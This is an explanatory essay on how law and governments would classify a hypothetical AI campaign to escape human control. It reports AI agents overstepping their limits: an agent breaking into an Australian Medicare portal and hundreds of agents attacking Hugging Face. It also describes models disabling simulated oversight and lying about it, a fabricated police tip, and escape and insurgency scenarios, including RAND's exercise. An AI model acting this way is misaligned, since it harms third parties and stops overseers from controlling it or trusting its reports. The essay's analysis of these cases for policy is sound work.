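# Could an AI campaign for freedom from human control count as war? How law, governments and armed forces would classify it

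## What is being classified, and why does the label matter?

Suppose that AI systems, without human instruction, acted together to end human control over them, and that people died. Classifying such a campaign would involve international law, criminal law and the law of emergencies. It might be an accident, a crime, a rebellion, a public emergency or an armed conflict. The classification would decide whether engineers, police officers or soldiers led the response, how much force they could use, and whose rights the state could restrict in the meantime.

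No such campaign has occurred, and there is still little research on the wider danger of losing control over AI. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) rated how likely smaller wars were to contribute to great-power war or terrorism as AI advances. They gave no such ratings for loss of control over AI because they found the mechanisms too speculative. Most of the basic legal rules on force, crime and emergencies are settled, but lawyers can argue only by analogy about how those rules would apply to AI systems that act on nobody's orders.

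### AI agents and loss of control

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human supervision. For example, an agent might read a firm's accounts, write a program to check them, run it and email the result, whereas a chatbot that drafts a letter is not an agent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents among an agent's typical actions. Delegation matters most here because many misbehaving programs working together start to look like a campaign rather than a fault in one program.

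Loss of control means that the responsible humans can no longer prevent, stop or contain what an AI system does. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, and under the competing versions loss of control would begin at different points in the same chain of events. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, prefers a version from the same report, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, because it excludes everything short of catastrophe.

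Other definitions require much less. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said the term "loss of control" was "poorly defined to date". On the broadest reading, a chatbot that bypasses one of its own safeguards has already escaped control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveys many such wordings and finds no common definition.

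Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think most writing on AI loss of control never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, control is always relative to a particular party and level of activity. A company can lose control of its AI agents while the state around it goes on running courts, hospitals and an army as before, and a good deal of law depends on whether the company or the state has lost control.

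People can also lose control of AI without a struggle. Bengio and colleagues call it passive loss of control when people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens, and active loss of control when AI systems behave in ways that undermine oversight. Only active loss of control could amount to a campaign. In February 2026, they judged that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of it, but that was before the incidents of the following summer.

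### The case in four stages

A liberation campaign, then, is the hypothetical case of AI systems acting together, uninstructed, to end human control over them. It unfolds in four stages:

- **Stage 1:** AI agents run outside their developer's control and publish a demand for freedom; nobody is hurt.
- **Stage 2:** a single day of disruption to power and hospitals kills people, then stops.
- **Stage 3:** coordinated attacks, some with seized drones, continue for months in one country.
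- **Stage 4:** human supporters join, and the systems also operate from sites in a second country.

Stage 2 adds deaths, but over a very short time. Stage 3 adds weapons and months of violence. Stage 4 adds human supporters and a border, and both change the legal analysis considerably. The human supporters are perhaps the most realistic part of the scenario. Bengio and colleagues note that some people may grow attached to AI systems and try to remove the restrictions on them for ethical reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that control could be lost because humans deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

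The rival definitions of loss of control may classify Stage 1 differently. It counts under the EU's wording, since the developer can no longer direct or shut down its own agents, but it might not under the version Gruetzemacher uses if engineers could restore control with a few days' work. Stage 2 is hard to classify because the disruption ends by itself, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether humans regained control or the systems merely stopped.

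### Persons and things

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Human beings have it, and so do companies, because the law creates them as persons. The law treats everything else as a thing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that this includes AI systems everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. When a thing does harm, courts look for a person to hold responsible, such as the manufacturer of a faulty product or the owner of an animal. If they find nobody, they treat the harm as an "act of god".

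A lawsuit can name goods as the defendant without giving them legal standing of their own, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1828. Alexander and colleagues explain that such a suit lets a court decide who may take possession of goods when their owner is absent or unknown.

So under present law, an AI system could not stand trial at any of the four stages, and its demand for freedom at Stage 1 would not be a legal claim that anyone had to answer. This could change, because the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has said that lawmakers may increasingly consider legal personality for some AI systems, though it is "not clear presently" that any is advanced enough to warrant it, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

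However, an AI system's status as a thing in domestic law does not settle whether its campaign could count as war. The law of armed conflict binds rebel groups even though they are rarely legal persons in the country they fight. Whether that law could treat a set of AI systems as such a group is one of the questions that can be argued only by analogy.

### Two bodies of law, and three ideas that people run together

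International law has two separate bodies of rules on force. The UN Charter governs when a state may use force against another state. It generally forbids force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself under Article 51 against an armed attack, meaning a grave use of force. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight, including whom they may attack and how they must treat prisoners and civilians. Lawyers deliberately keep the two apart, so an army that defends its country lawfully can still commit war crimes, and a captured soldier from the aggressor's side is still protected as a prisoner of war.

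The Charter's rules have little bearing on the liberation campaign until Stage 4, because a state that fights machines on its own soil is not using force against another state. Once the systems operate from a second country, striking them means striking that country's territory.

The prevailing view among states is that both the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict govern military uses of AI, as the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* notes, citing a UN General Assembly resolution among other evidence. That view covers AI used by armed forces and does not settle how to treat AI that serves no army. Most of the law of armed conflict also applies only once a conflict exists. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes the duty to review new weapons as one of its few rules that also apply in peacetime.

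"War", "armed conflict" and "emergency" are three different legal ideas. War in the strict sense is a formal status that a state enters by declaration, and some constitutions attach special powers to it. Armed conflict is a factual situation that makes the law of armed conflict apply, whether or not anyone has declared war. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982 without either declaring war, and the Geneva Conventions still applied. An emergency is a status under a country's own law that a government proclaims to gain powers it normally lacks. It doesn't require an enemy, and many governments proclaimed one in 2020 because of COVID-19.

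The three can therefore differ. A government might proclaim an emergency at Stage 2 and never declare war, and its lawyers might still conclude at Stage 3 that an armed conflict had begun, regardless of what ministers called it.

### Five labels and what each one switches on

If the deaths count as an accident or product failure, the company that built the system leads the response, alongside regulators and rescue services. They switch the system off, make repairs and compensate victims. The state gains no new right to use force and can't restrict anyone's liberty beyond what safety law already allows. Bengio and colleagues, who are scientists, not judges, in effect start from this label when they list loss of control under "malfunctions", next to ordinary unreliability.

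If a government classifies the campaign as a crime, police and prosecutors take charge of the response. International policing standards let officers kill only when they cannot otherwise protect life. The rights most at risk are those of suspects, who under current law must be people or companies, such as someone who released the AI agents or disabled a safeguard.

Rebellion is also a crime, but against the state itself. Many countries allow the government to use troops against an armed uprising, alongside or instead of the police, and punish participants more heavily than ordinary offenders. The troops must still follow the rules for policing unless the fighting amounts to an armed conflict.

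A public emergency affects much more of ordinary life. The executive leads, usually under powers that the legislature granted in advance. It can impose curfews, requisition equipment and close networks, and these orders can bind people who have done nothing wrong. Human rights treaties let a state suspend some rights in a grave enough emergency, though never the ban on torture. Declaring an emergency does not by itself give anyone wider authority to kill.

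In an armed conflict, the armed forces lead. They may generally kill enemy fighters who have not surrendered, and they don't have to try to arrest them first. They may destroy a military target even when they expect civilians to die, so long as those deaths are not excessive compared with the military gain. People who live near a target therefore face a risk that no police operation could lawfully impose on them. The state may also detain some people without charging them with a crime.

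More than one label can apply at once. Police still investigate murders during an armed conflict, and a manufacturer can owe damages during an emergency. Limits on force still matter when the opponent is software, because force can harm people nearby, such as technicians in the building, patients on the same power supply and, at Stage 4, the supporters.

Gruetzemacher's plan for responding to such events, which is about crisis management and not law, shows what is at stake in the classification. It separates accidental loss of control, such as many systems interacting faster than people can follow, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control. For accidents, Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt a falling stock market, because the trouble ends once the systems stop reacting to one another. An adversary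 adapts, so the response has to escalate, with authorisation at the level of national security. In the most extreme response, the authorities shut down power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Doing that in response to a software fault would itself be a disaster.

Officials would also have to choose a label early, on poor evidence. Stage 2 on its own could look like a bad software update. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, one problem they raised was that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes it hard for investigators to reproduce what happened. They also discussed the need for consistent terms for classifying incidents.

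### Can software "go rogue"?

Some of the disagreement is about whether AI agents can "go rogue". Critics object that the phrase misdescribes software, because a program pursues the goals people gave it, within limits people set. In their view, if it does harm, somebody chose a bad goal, left a gap in its safeguards or deployed it too soon, and calling the machine rogue excuses that person. There is evidence for this. Bengio and colleagues describe tests in which models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it, but the researchers had given them a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", so the models were hardly rebelling. Chin and colleagues mention a more radical argument, from a 2021 work by Lee, that people never had control and so cannot lose it.

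The argument's weak point is its premise that people set the goals. Developers train current models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what the training will produce. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody had asked for that, but the agent was not revolting either, so neither "rogue" nor "pursuing the goals people set" describes its behaviour well.

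Classification has to cover harm that nobody intended, and the newest official term can be applied without deciding what machines want. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary guidance on the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order now requires federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an SI control incident involves significant uninstructed actions by one or more AI agents that compromise the controls their operator imposed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any hostile outsider directed the action. If an attacker hijacks an agent with planted text, the agent's resulting actions count as instructed.

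By that test, Stage 1 is already an SI control incident, although nobody is hurt. Stage 4 is harder to classify. If the human supporters begin giving the agents orders, the actions that follow are arguably no longer uninstructed, so part of the campaign would fall outside the definition just as it becomes more dangerous.

The objection still matters for deciding who is to blame. A careless or reckless person is probably behind most harm by an AI system, and a court should look for one, though it may not always find one. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Commission's concern about cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for the harm an AI system causes. How much this matters depends on the label. Serious crimes, including rebellion, ordinarily require a guilty mind, which means a human one. A public emergency, such as a flood,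 requires no mind at all. The tests for armed conflict depend more on violence and organisation than on motive, and nobody has yet had to apply them to software.

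## What have governments done so far, in real incidents and in exercises?

Governments have already dealt with AI agents that broke into computer systems without being told to, and American officials have rehearsed a much worse scenario in a tabletop exercise. In the best-documented real case, the government sent cybersecurity staff, complained to the company and promised new regulation. Participants in the exercise talked about an act of war, but only on the assumption that China was behind the attack.

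### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI AI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare website, which is run by the agency Services Australia. The agent was an internal system that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

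The damage was small. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public page without a password. It had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records or kept its access. "Our models took actions we did not intend," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). The incident falls short even of Stage 1, because the agent was seeking health statistics and did not demand freedom.

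The Australian government knew nothing of this for almost three months. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of its agents' activity, but the company did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. It said it had been checking the facts in the meantime. At least a third of the delay therefore came after OpenAI had documented the breach. The whole delay was 83 days by the Australian calendar. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* gives 84, which fits a count from 18 June, the date in San Francisco at the time.

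OpenAI then emailed a warning about a "security vulnerability" to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, and nobody noticed it until a routine check of the inbox the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, at 5.30 that evening and took the portal offline half an hour later. The directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team the next day.

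On 18 September a briefing for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, again described the breach as "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the government's AI Safety Institute, which had opened earlier that year, learned of the breach the next day, nine days after OpenAI's email. One of the minister's representatives had asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute yet, and suggested doing so soon "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's head of information security replied that work so far had focused on getting the matter "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective".

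Officials did classify the event, but without debating what kind of event it was. An email about a vulnerability went to people whose job is fixing vulnerabilities, and they rated it by what had happened to their data. "Low" was fair by that measure, but it didn't reflect the fact that nobody had told the agent to break in, which was the oddest part of the incident.

### What ministers called it, and what followed

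The language changed once the breach became public. On 23 September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an AI agent had "infiltrated" the portal. He called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said he had conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He objected as much to the late and obscure notification as to the break-in. The government's later media release used the phrase "a rogue AI agent", according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents. By November Albanese was calling the direct implications "minor", but he warned that a similar failure elsewhere might be more serious.

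No minister called the breach an armed attack or a use of force in the remarks these outlets quoted. That is unsurprising, since the agent read some files and wrote one. Whether the law could ever attribute the actions of a private company's agent to the United States is a separate question.

People with defence connections did take part, but the response was not military. The Signals Directorate belongs to the defence portfolio, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles is also defence minister, and National Cyber Security Coordinator Michelle McGuinness is a lieutenant general. The directorate's recorded part was to help Services Australia understand the breach and to arrange calls with OpenAI. Even in a worse incident, defence involvement would not necessarily mean a military response, since many countries keep their best cyber specialists in or near the defence ministry.

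The Australian government set up a taskforce and commissioned a "rapid review". The prime minister's department ran the review with the cyber coordinator, the Office of AI, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised and announced its own Australian task force to prevent further incidents.

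In October, OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence to the Australian parliament. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents and acknowledged that notifying anyone was currently up to them, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It has not released the review itself, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the main plans are for a new AI safety regulator and for independent model assessments by the AI Safety Institute. The regulator would be able to impose large penalties on companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models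 or fail to report incidents quickly. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

The recommendations are more tentative than some of the headlines. The one on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as hacking by AI agents. The one on criminal law is that agencies consider options, which could include a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty of this offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop.

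Under that offence, the crime would be the company's failure to take reasonable steps. This would avoid a difficulty in applying criminal law to AI, because a prosecutor would not have to show that the software had a guilty mind or that anyone at the company wanted the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said it should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". He was comparing the AI system to a gun, for which somebody is always responsible, and that comparison leaves little room for treating the system as an enemy.

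Nobody has faced charges over the Medicare breach, and no court has considered whether OpenAI or its staff committed an offence. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which relays a news story on the announcement, says the agent accessed the data "without breaking any current law", but the police answer doesn't support that claim.

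### A larger breach, and the companies' monopoly on the facts

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, involved far more agents a few weeks later. OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

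Hundreds of cooperating agents look much more like a campaign than one agent in a statistics portal, but the known official response was still an inquiry into a company. In September, Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, also confirmed a probe of the AI industry that month. According to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), that probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so it was not simply a reaction to the disclosure.

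On 23 September the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, at a meeting on AI and international security. The Council is the one international body that can authorise the use of force. But a briefing creates no commitments, and the Council can discuss a topic without anyone treating a particular incident as an attack.

Other incidents were also discovered late, as in the Australian case. In the TechRadar article, an executive of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. The executive's own tally is over 80, but it is harder to check, and Mitiga works in the field. According to the article, Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to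 the Philadelphia police, and Google needed about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

When a government learns of an incident from the developer months later, it also gets the developer's description of it, which in Australia's case was a "security vulnerability". Stage 1 would differ because the agents would publish their demand themselves, and officials would have to comment on it the same day.

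### The American definition of a control incident

The US government has gone furthest in giving such events their own name. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, the NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, introduced the term "SI control incident" for significant uninstructed actions that breach an operator's controls. The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. An operator's controls can be explicit or implicit, and include limits on the task and measures that ensure human oversight.

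The definition covers development and testing as well as ordinary use, and it applies whether or not the agent affects anyone outside the company. The definition also covers implicit limits, so an operator can't escape it by saying they never told an agent not to hack a health ministry. Staying out of other people's servers is presumably an implicit limit on a research task. The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

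A control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident, which US law already defined as, roughly, an event that unlawfully endangers information or an information system, or that violates security rules. In a cybersecurity incident, the information or the system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, and the target might not be a computer. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery without authority, contact outsiders or make unauthorised financial transactions.

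The Medicare breach appears to have been both a cybersecurity incident, because its target was a government portal, and a control incident, because an agent on a research task broke into a server that nobody had directed it to enter. The American guidance has no force in Australia and came out months after the event, but it covers the agent's undirected action, which the Australian rating of "low" left out.

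The definition excludes hijacked agents and models with a backdoor secretly built in by an attacker, because it distinguishes AI that is the source of an incident from AI that is the target. A hijacked agent is the target of an ordinary cyberattack, and the remedy is to find the attacker and fix the vulnerability. When an agent exceeds its task with no attacker involved, investigators have to examine its training, its instructions and the controls around it. National Law Review's test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

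The TechRadar article objects that this creates a blind spot for the organisations that agents break into. They suffer the same damage whether or not an attacker hijacked the agent, and they usually can't tell which happened. The objection is fair as a point about usefulness, but the excluded cases can still count as cybersecurity incidents.

The exclusion is more awkward for classifying a liberation campaign, because investigators have to rule out a human attacker before they can be sure they have a control incident. That attribution could take weeks. This is speculation, but a hostile state that had planted a backdoor would have good reason to make the result look like a spontaneous revolt, including a demand for freedom.

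The ten practices are closer to engineering guidance than to military planning. They are all voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and NSA (2026) announced the document as advice to organisations. The practices include limiting what an agent can reach, running drills, preserving evidence, shutting down undesired activity, and notifying affected parties and the government. According to the document, developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Three US agencies, one of them part of the defence establishment, therefore now treat uninstructed break-ins by agents as a routine hazard of developing them.

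NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response and is considering two parts, MeriTalk reported. The first would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines. Participants at its workshop on the subject warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, which is a reason to settle procedures beforehand.

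### RAND's robot insurgency

The only evidence of how governments would respond to a case in which people die comes from exercises. The most relevant is a scenario that RAND, an American research organisation with a long history of defence work, ran four times over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Robot Insurgency". The participants played cabinet-level officials on a committee of the US National Security Council, which advises the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

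Each run used different people, 50 in all. Seven were current or former principals, the senior officials whose roles the game simulates, and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied between runs. The third had no principals and mostly junior analysts, while the fourth had only current and former officials.

The game lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. The players had to advise the president on how to respond without knowing who was responsible.

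In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. Their motives were unknown and they did not communicate. The first turn resembles Stage 2 of the liberation campaign. The second reaches further than Stage 4 but lacks the human supporters and the stated demand.

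In every run, the players' first concern was who had launched the attack, especially whether China was involved. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and they wanted an assertive response that would prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

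These responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Pacific while asking it for close help with a global computer emergency. A wrong guess in the first week about who was responsible might therefore do more damage than the original attack. Some measures made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous drones and vehicles.

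The label changed depending on who was behind the attack, even though the 26 deaths and the damage were the same in each case. Smith and colleagues record the phrase "act of war" for a Chinese attack but no equivalent judgement about the AI agents. That fits the intuition that war is something states do to each other, though "act of war" is a political expression here, not a legal finding that an armed attack had occurred.

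Even after the culprit turned out to be software, players in all four runs wanted to counterattack in the second turn. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area and could hit a hospital's computers as well as the agents'. They also asked for rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, because they thought no existing ones suited an autonomous opponent in cyberspace. So a government might well resort to weapons without ever deciding that it was at war.

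The players were less sure that they could act effectively. They doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of connected machines at short notice, since private companies own most of them and many come from abroad. In one run, players pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to coordinate a response. Players also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, and a better understanding of what an AI agent might want, in case anyone could communicate with it.

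In two of the runs, players disagreed about whether ordinary people should take part in civil defence, including by smashing machines that could become dangerous. Some thought the scale of the threat might justify it. Others replied that vigilantes might make things worse by destroying equipment needed for the recovery. The problem would be harder still at Stage 4, because some members of the public would be on the other side.

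The exercise is weak evidence of what a real government would do. Fifty people took part, two thirds of them analysts, and RAND had invited many of them because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it. The script included military options against states in the first turn, which probably encouraged talk of China. RAND then told the players that AI agents were responsible, which a real cabinet might never know for certain. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Above all, nobody asked the players for a legal ruling, and a remark about an act of war in a two-hour game is not the considered view of a government lawyer. The finding that attribution comes first is more reliable than the others because it came up in all four runs, with very different groups.

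Like RAND, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has used scenarios in this way. In 2025 it held a scenario exercise on AI with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Players in all four RAND runs thought that a back channel to China about rogue AI agents would help, provided the two sides set it up before a crisis. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a similar channel for AI incidents, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

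In a case like RAND's, the channel's value would depend on trust at a time when trust would be hard to establish. In the first turn, China was both the leading suspect and a potential partner. If China said that the agents belonged to no one, it could be telling the truth or hiding its own role. Perhaps the most the channel could do is carry technical evidence that the other side could check for itself.

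### How bad is it?

Loss of control over AI has no agreed severity scale like those for hurricanes and earthquakes. NIST, NSA and CISA say that control incidents may vary in severity with factors such as what the agents did and how far they affected internal or external systems. They leave severity scores to future work and, for now, ask each organisation to set its own criteria. A company could therefore decide for itself whether its agent's behaviour was serious enough to trigger the stronger measures.

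Researchers have proposed scales for grading loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* grades events by severity and persistence, from deviation through bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. The Medicare breach would score low on both measures, since it did little damage and OpenAI found no sign of continuing access. Stage 2 would be severe but brief, while Stage 3 would be severe and last for months. Measuring persistence is useful because a scale that counted only deaths might rank a single deadly day above a long campaign that killed fewer people, although the campaign is the better candidate for an armed conflict.

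Gruetzemacher's plan instead sorts incidents by cause, as accidental or adversarial. Officials would need to know both severity and cause. A minister could use a severity score to decide how many engineers, police officers or soldiers to send, but the RAND players knew how many people had died and still could not choose a response until they knew who was responsible.

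## Can an AI declare war, or a government declare war on one?

An AI system cannot declare war in the legal sense, because only a state can. A legislature could pass a resolution declaring war on AI systems, which might have some effect at home but would have none in international law. Both answers follow from an old distinction between enemies and criminals.

### Enemies and bandits

The Roman jurist Pomponius, writing in the second century, defined enemies as those who declare war on Rome or on whom Rome publicly declares war, and classed everyone else as robbers or bandits. According to Justinian's Digest, the sixth-century collection that preserves this rule, a Roman captured by an enemy became a slave in law, but one captured by bandits remained free, because bandits could not acquire the rights that war gave. The definition did not depend on the number of bandits or the damage they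 did.

Dinstein's *The Initiation, Suspension, and Termination of War* gives the modern definition of a declaration of war as a formal announcement by the constitutionally competent authority of a state. The declaration fixes when war with a named enemy begins, and it takes effect whether or not the other state agrees.

Scholars argued for centuries about whether states had to announce a war before starting it. In 1904, Japanese torpedo boats attacked Russian warships before Japan had delivered a declaration. Värk (2017) recounts in *Declared and Undeclared Wars* that the outcry led to a treaty three years later. Article 1 of that treaty, Hague Convention III of 1907, requires "previous and explicit warning" before hostilities, according to the text published by the U.S. State Department. The warning can be a declaration of war with reasons or an ultimatum with a conditional declaration.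 Article 3 limits the duty to wars between states that joined the convention. The warning could be very short, since the conference rejected a Dutch proposal for 24 hours' notice.

Each country's constitution determines who can declare war. The US Constitution, as reproduced in Dickinson College's *The Prize Cases*, gives Congress the power "To declare War". Article 35 of the French constitution requires Parliament to authorise a declaration. Neither text specifies whom or what war may be declared against.

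### Why declarations have almost disappeared

States seldom declared war even before 1907. Värk cites a British officer, John Frederick Maurice, who searched the years from 1700 to 1870 for formal declarations and found fewer than ten. After the First World War, new treaties restricted "war", which gave governments a reason to avoid declaring it, and some fought without using the word. Japan called its 1931 invasion of Manchuria an "incident" and claimed that the rules of warfare did not apply to it. Mussolini called his conquest of Abyssinia an "expedition".

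The treaties of the 1940s closed this loophole. The UN Charter prohibits "force" instead of "war". Common Article 2, which is identical in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, applies them to "all cases of declared war or of any other armed conflict" between states, even if one of them denies that a state of war exists. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes and interprets these rules, and its *How Is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024) confirms that either a declaration of war or actual fighting is enough to trigger the Conventions.

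Between states, therefore, a declaration is enough but isn't necessary. Several Latin American countries declared war on Germany in the Second World War and never fought it. Today, the Conventions would apply to a war like that under Common Article 2, even without any fighting. Undeclared wars, such as the Falklands War, are more common.

Dinstein gives two main reasons why governments are reluctant to declare war. A declaration automatically triggers the laws of neutrality, which a government may not want, and wars of aggression are now illegal, so governments prefer to call their wars something else. The US Congress last declared war in 1942. The duty to declare war has "fallen into disuse", according to the ICRC's online casebook, but the ICRC also thinks it is too early to rule out declared war altogether.

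### A civil war needs no declaration

The liberation campaign would begin inside a country, so the law on rebellions is a closer guide than the law on wars between countries. The leading American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Prize Cases* of 1863. In 1861, President Lincoln had ordered a blockade of the ports of the seceding Southern states, and the navy had seized merchant ships under it. Such seizures were lawful only in war, and Congress had not declared one. The ships' owners also argued that Southerners were rebels and traitors, and that only foreigners could be "enemies" whose property the navy could take.

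The Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four. Justice Robert Grier wrote that a civil war "is never solemnly declared" and becomes a war through the number, power and organisation of the people who fight it. He wrote that the world treats rebels as parties to a war when they hold territory and have declared independence, organised armies and begun hostilities. He also took a cruder test from older English writers, who asked whether the revolt had forced the courts to close. The president, he wrote, had to meet the war as he found it, "without waiting for Congress to baptize it with a name".

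However, Grier also held that the president decides whether a rebellion has in fact grown into a war, and that courts must accept his decision rather than examine the facts themselves. If American courts took the same approach at Stage 3, they might do little to challenge a president who called the campaign a war, at least on that point.

The campaign would only partly match Grier's description. At Stage 3, AI systems would have begun hostilities and might be well organised, but they would hold no territory in the usual sense, and Grier assumed that the rebels were people. His list includes a declaration of independence, so a manifesto might count as one relevant fact among several, but it would not be enough alone. The modern international test for an armed conflict inside one country also differs from Grier's.

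Calling the rebellion a war did not make the rebels' cause lawful. Vladeck's *The Prize Cases and the "Dual Theory" of the Civil War* describes how the Confederacy remained a treasonous insurrection while its soldiers received the protections of lawful combatants. Lincoln worried that European powers would recognise the Confederacy, so he avoided arguments that might encourage them.

### Bin Laden's declarations

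The closest precedent for a declaration of war by something other than a state comes from Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. In August 1996 he issued a "Declaration of Jihad Against the Americans". In February 1998 he and several allies published a second statement calling on Muslims to kill Americans, including civilians.

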